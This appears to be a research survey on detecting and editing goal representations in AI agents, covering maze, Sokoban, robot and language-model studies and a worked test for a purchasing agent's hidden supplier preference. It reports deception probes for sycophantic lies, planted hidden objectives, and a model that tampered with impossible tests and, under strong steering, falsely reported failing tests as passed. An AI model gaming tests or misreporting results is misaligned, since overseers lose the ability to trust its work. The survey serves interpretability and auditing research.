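Further training of a model can also make deception probes less effective. Probes for factual, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on every type, including sycophantic lies. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the narrower probes had missed, but finding it required labeled examples of each type.

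## What would show that a model represents a goal and acts on it?

To say that a system has a goal is to predict how it will act in many situations, including ones where reaching the target takes different steps. One successful edit can't support a claim that broad. Imagine an agent on a line that moves one step at a time toward a target. If x is its position and g is the target, its move is

$$\text{move} = \operatorname{sign}(g - x)$$

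where 1 is a step to the right and −1 a step to the left. With the target at 5, an agent at position 3 steps right. Suppose an edit makes it step left instead. The edit may have moved the target to 2, or it may simply push the agent leftward. Repeating the edit at position 1 separates these explanations, because an agent with its target at 2 steps right from there, while an agent with a leftward push steps left.

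Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, take three criteria for a goal encoding from the philosopher Bratman's theory of planning. The encoding should exist before the action begins, lead to different actions in different surroundings, and last until the action is complete.

Language models are harder to test because they also represent goals that they only describe. Suppose an assistant books a trip to Rome for its user and also summarizes an email from a colleague who wants to go to Oslo. A probe might decode both destinations equally well. Changing the colleague's destination in the activations should change the summary but not the booking. A researcher who looked only at the summary might conclude from this change that the model pursues the colleague's goal. The test therefore needs a situation in which the described goal and the model's own task require different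 actions.

### A maze agent that seeks cheese

Goals are easiest to study in small agents when researchers know the agents' possible targets. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes an image of a maze as input and chooses a move. An earlier team had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

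About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values near the cheese. When they set a single value in one of these channels to 5.5, the agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The route to that place differs from maze to maze, so a push in one fixed direction cannot explain the result.

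The edits only partly controlled where the network moved. For each square, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, those scores correspond to a 1.3% or 2.6% chance of reaching the target without making any other moves. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese outside these channels.

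The researchers also copied the values of the 11 channels from one maze into another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Because the network had produced these values itself, this is better evidence that it ordinarily uses these channels than the experiment with the value of 5.5. One would expect the 40% figure to be well below 100%, since the best move can be the same for two different cheese locations.

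The channels probably represent where the cheese is rather than a preference for reaching it. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Mini and colleagues also computed a cheese vector by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. To show that they had edited the preference itself, researchers would have to make the agent choose the corner over the cheese without changing its information about where the cheese is.

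### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets. They used linear probes to predict, for each square, which side the agent will next enter from, if at all, and which direction it will next push a box off that square. The predictions often form connected routes. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

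Bush and colleagues then built levels where either the agent or a box could take a short or a long route. The agent normally uses the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
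|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each type had 200 levels, but these were 25 designs, each in eight orientations. The effect of random vectors on the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some of them diverted the agent quite often. The probe vectors still did much better on average.

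These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent still put every box on a target, and it worked out the remaining moves for the longer route. This is good evidence that it acts on the decoded plan. An edit that redirected the goal would have to make the agent push boxes somewhere other than the targets.

### Where reading and steering came apart in robots

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims about a feature in a robot policy. The feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it from the policy's activations on familiar inputs. It is strongly decodable if the probe stays correct, without retraining, when researchers change the inputs that the feature depends on. It is steerable if editing the activations along the probe's direction makes the robot act as it would if the feature had really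 changed.

Their feature was task progress, measured as the share of time left in a successful run. In π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, a probe read progress very accurately (R² = 0.95). But when the researchers changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction, the probe's output hardly changed, even though the robot was now making no progress on the instructed task. They trained another probe, at a later layer, on data that included such swaps labeled as no progress. This probe responded to the swaps, but its R² on normal runs was only 0.33. Because its training included swaps, it doesn't meet their definition of strong decodability.

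Steering failed. A push meant to advance progress by 20% disappeared from the probes' readings after the first layer, and the actions did not match those from later in the demonstration. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that they tested only one direction, layer and strength. The test was also demanding, because the right action later in a run depends on where the arm and the objects are by then, which a progress signal doesn't specify.

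The same robot policy represented a goal that it didn't pursue. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten runs. When the researchers instead swapped the positions of the target and another object, the robot grasped the target in only 3 of 18 runs. The policy had apparently memorized where to reach. Yet the retrained probe could tell the altered instructions from the originals, so the activations contained information about the instruction that didn't determine the robot's target.

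Buurmeijer and colleagues had more success with π0.5 when they used their probe-based edits to steer how it grasped objects and which ones it chose. On a real robot, the edits raised the share of runs in which the robot took a coffee-filled mug by the handle from 14% to 74%, compared with 46% for a changed prompt. When the robot had to pick up an item for a blender, it chose a banana over a metal fork in all 50 runs with the edits, up from 52%.

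The edits always bring the probe's reading into its target range, but about a quarter of the grasps were still wrong. Of these results, the effect on the choice of object comes closest to a change of goal. But the researchers fitted the probes on runs of the same tasks, so the results don't show that the edit would redirect the robot in a new scene.

### Goals in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through text grids toward a marked square. A nonlinear probe correctly labeled 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but often labeled their neighbors as goals too. The researchers then paired grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and had no best move in common. Copying activations between them at any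 one of three layers changed none of 456 moves. Copying activations at all layers changed the move, but only when done at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. Replacing all the activations at the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, so this result doesn't identify a direction for the goal.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a grid with a key and a locked door. A probe on the last few reasoning tokens could read how settled the model was on its next move. Steering at those tokens toward a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens redirected the model in 20.8% of cases. Steering may have failed because a signal for how settled a choice is need not indicate which move the model has chosen.

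Editing the written reasoning worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the second-favorite move was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident it had been. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A model that reasons in words can therefore keep part of its plan in the text, which remains available as input when it generates later tokens.

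Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar reliance on the text in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. Their prompts listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output carries the next sub-task. Three tokens before the relevant code began, they could turn this output into a verbal description over 90% of the time. Transplanting the output from Python into C++ made the model write C++ code for the same operation about 87% of the time. This meets the criterion of different actions in different surroundings, although the scoring also counted partial implementations.

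Blocking these 122 heads from reading the task had little effect, but blocking 250 heads sharply reduced performance, so the model has redundant routes for getting the task information. It also appears to read the goal repeatedly. Passing information to a later token takes a transformer at least one layer, so an encoding that forms at layer 40 of 64 could travel at most 24 tokens if it moved one token at a time, but the sub-goals lasted for more than 30 tokens. Changing what the 250 heads read from the task description made the model switch to the other prompt's next sub-task about 94% of the time. An edit at a single token may therefore fail because the model reads the original goal again at the next token.

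These copied states came from ordinary prompts, so the experiment comes close to showing that the models use such states on ordinary inputs. But the goal was an item on a list that the user supplied, and the models did not reliably keep their sub-goals when they met obstacles.

Evidence is weaker for goals that no prompt states. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation that correctly ordered all 20 held-out sentence pairs for each concept. This test only decoded the concepts from sentences about them, so the directions might track a topic. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert, in two models. A sparse autoencoder feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the activations came from full transcripts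 in which the model was already promoting the dessert, so the feature may reflect what the model had written rather than its goal.

Reward-seeking is one kind of hidden goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The proposed test gives the model diverging beliefs about its grader and its developer, then checks which beliefs its behavior follows. The test can show what the behavior depends on without locating a direction.

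Steering can also reduce reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that vectors from coding tasks also reduced it in other domains. This shows that the vectors can control behavior, but cheating can fall for reasons other than a changed goal. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories that contained no cheating to compute a direction for how badly a task is going. In Qwen3.6-27B, activations moved along this direction in the ten turns before the model tampered with impossible tests. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%. Subtracting twice as much cut it to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. Someone who measured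 only cheating would have chosen the larger amount. The natural rise before cheating was also only about a tenth as large as the moderate amount subtracted.

| Study | What the researchers decoded | Control by intervention | Use on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | location of the goal | only by copying all layers | not shown |
| Okcu and colleagues | how settled the next move is | steering no better than random | not shown |
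| Sen Sharma and colleagues | next sub-task in the prompt | yes, across programming languages | partly |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | how badly the task is going | yes, in both directions | not shown |

None of these studies shows that a language model, on ordinary inputs, uses a represented goal that its prompt doesn't state.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company's purchasing agent, built on a language model, mostly orders paper and furniture from Alder and ink and cables from Birch, even when other offers are cheaper and no instruction favors either supplier. The hypothesis is that the model represents a favored supplier and acts to send it orders. The test needs products from both groups so that the favored supplier varies.

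**Decoding.** The researchers record activations before the agent names a supplier, and subtract the average for Birch products from the average for Alder products. The resulting direction should also separate products that they did not use to compute it, or it may only track the kind of product. The prompts mention a colleague's favorite supplier, which has no bearing on the order and varies independently. The researchers also compute a direction for the colleague's favorite.

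**Editing.** The researchers copy the position along the first direction from Birch runs into Alder runs. They do this at every later token, in case the model recomputes its favorite. Suppose the agent normally orders from Alder in 80% of runs for Alder products and 20% for Birch products. If the edit lowers the first rate to 35%, it reproduces 45 of the 60 percentage points between the two rates. Because the edit is no larger than the differences between ordinary runs, this is evidence about how the model ordinarily uses the direction. Edits of the same size in random directions should leave the first rate near 80%.

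The edited agent should also take whatever steps the new goal requires. If Birch is missing from the list of offers, it should search for Birch, and if Birch takes orders only by email, it should write one. If it can only put "Birch" where it would have put "Alder" on a form, the edit has changed a word and not the goal. Editing the representation of the colleague's favorite supplier should change what the agent says about the colleague but not where it orders.

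To test whether the edit works through the model's normal processing, the researchers repeat it with later neurons clamped to their usual ranges for Birch orders. If the effect disappears, it may have depended on abnormal activity, though it could still depend on such activity if it survives. They also check that the edited agent reads prices and stock correctly, since it might choose Birch only because it misreads Alder's offer.

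**Looking for copies.** The model may hold the same information elsewhere, so after removing the direction, they fit new probes at later layers and other tokens. They remove the directions these probes find and repeat until no probe can identify the agent's favorite. The 60-point gap should then shrink, while removing the same number of random directions should leave it about the same. If the gap stays and the agent still works normally, its preference does not depend on the information the probes could detect.

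**Predicting behavior in a new task.** The researchers choose a task that involves no purchasing, such as deciding which supplier to remind about the deadline for a yearly contract, and write down what the agent should do before they run it. If the agent aims to send business to its favorite supplier, it should remind that supplier, and the edit should change which one it reminds. If the edit doesn't affect the reminder, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the direction controls which supplier the agent orders from.
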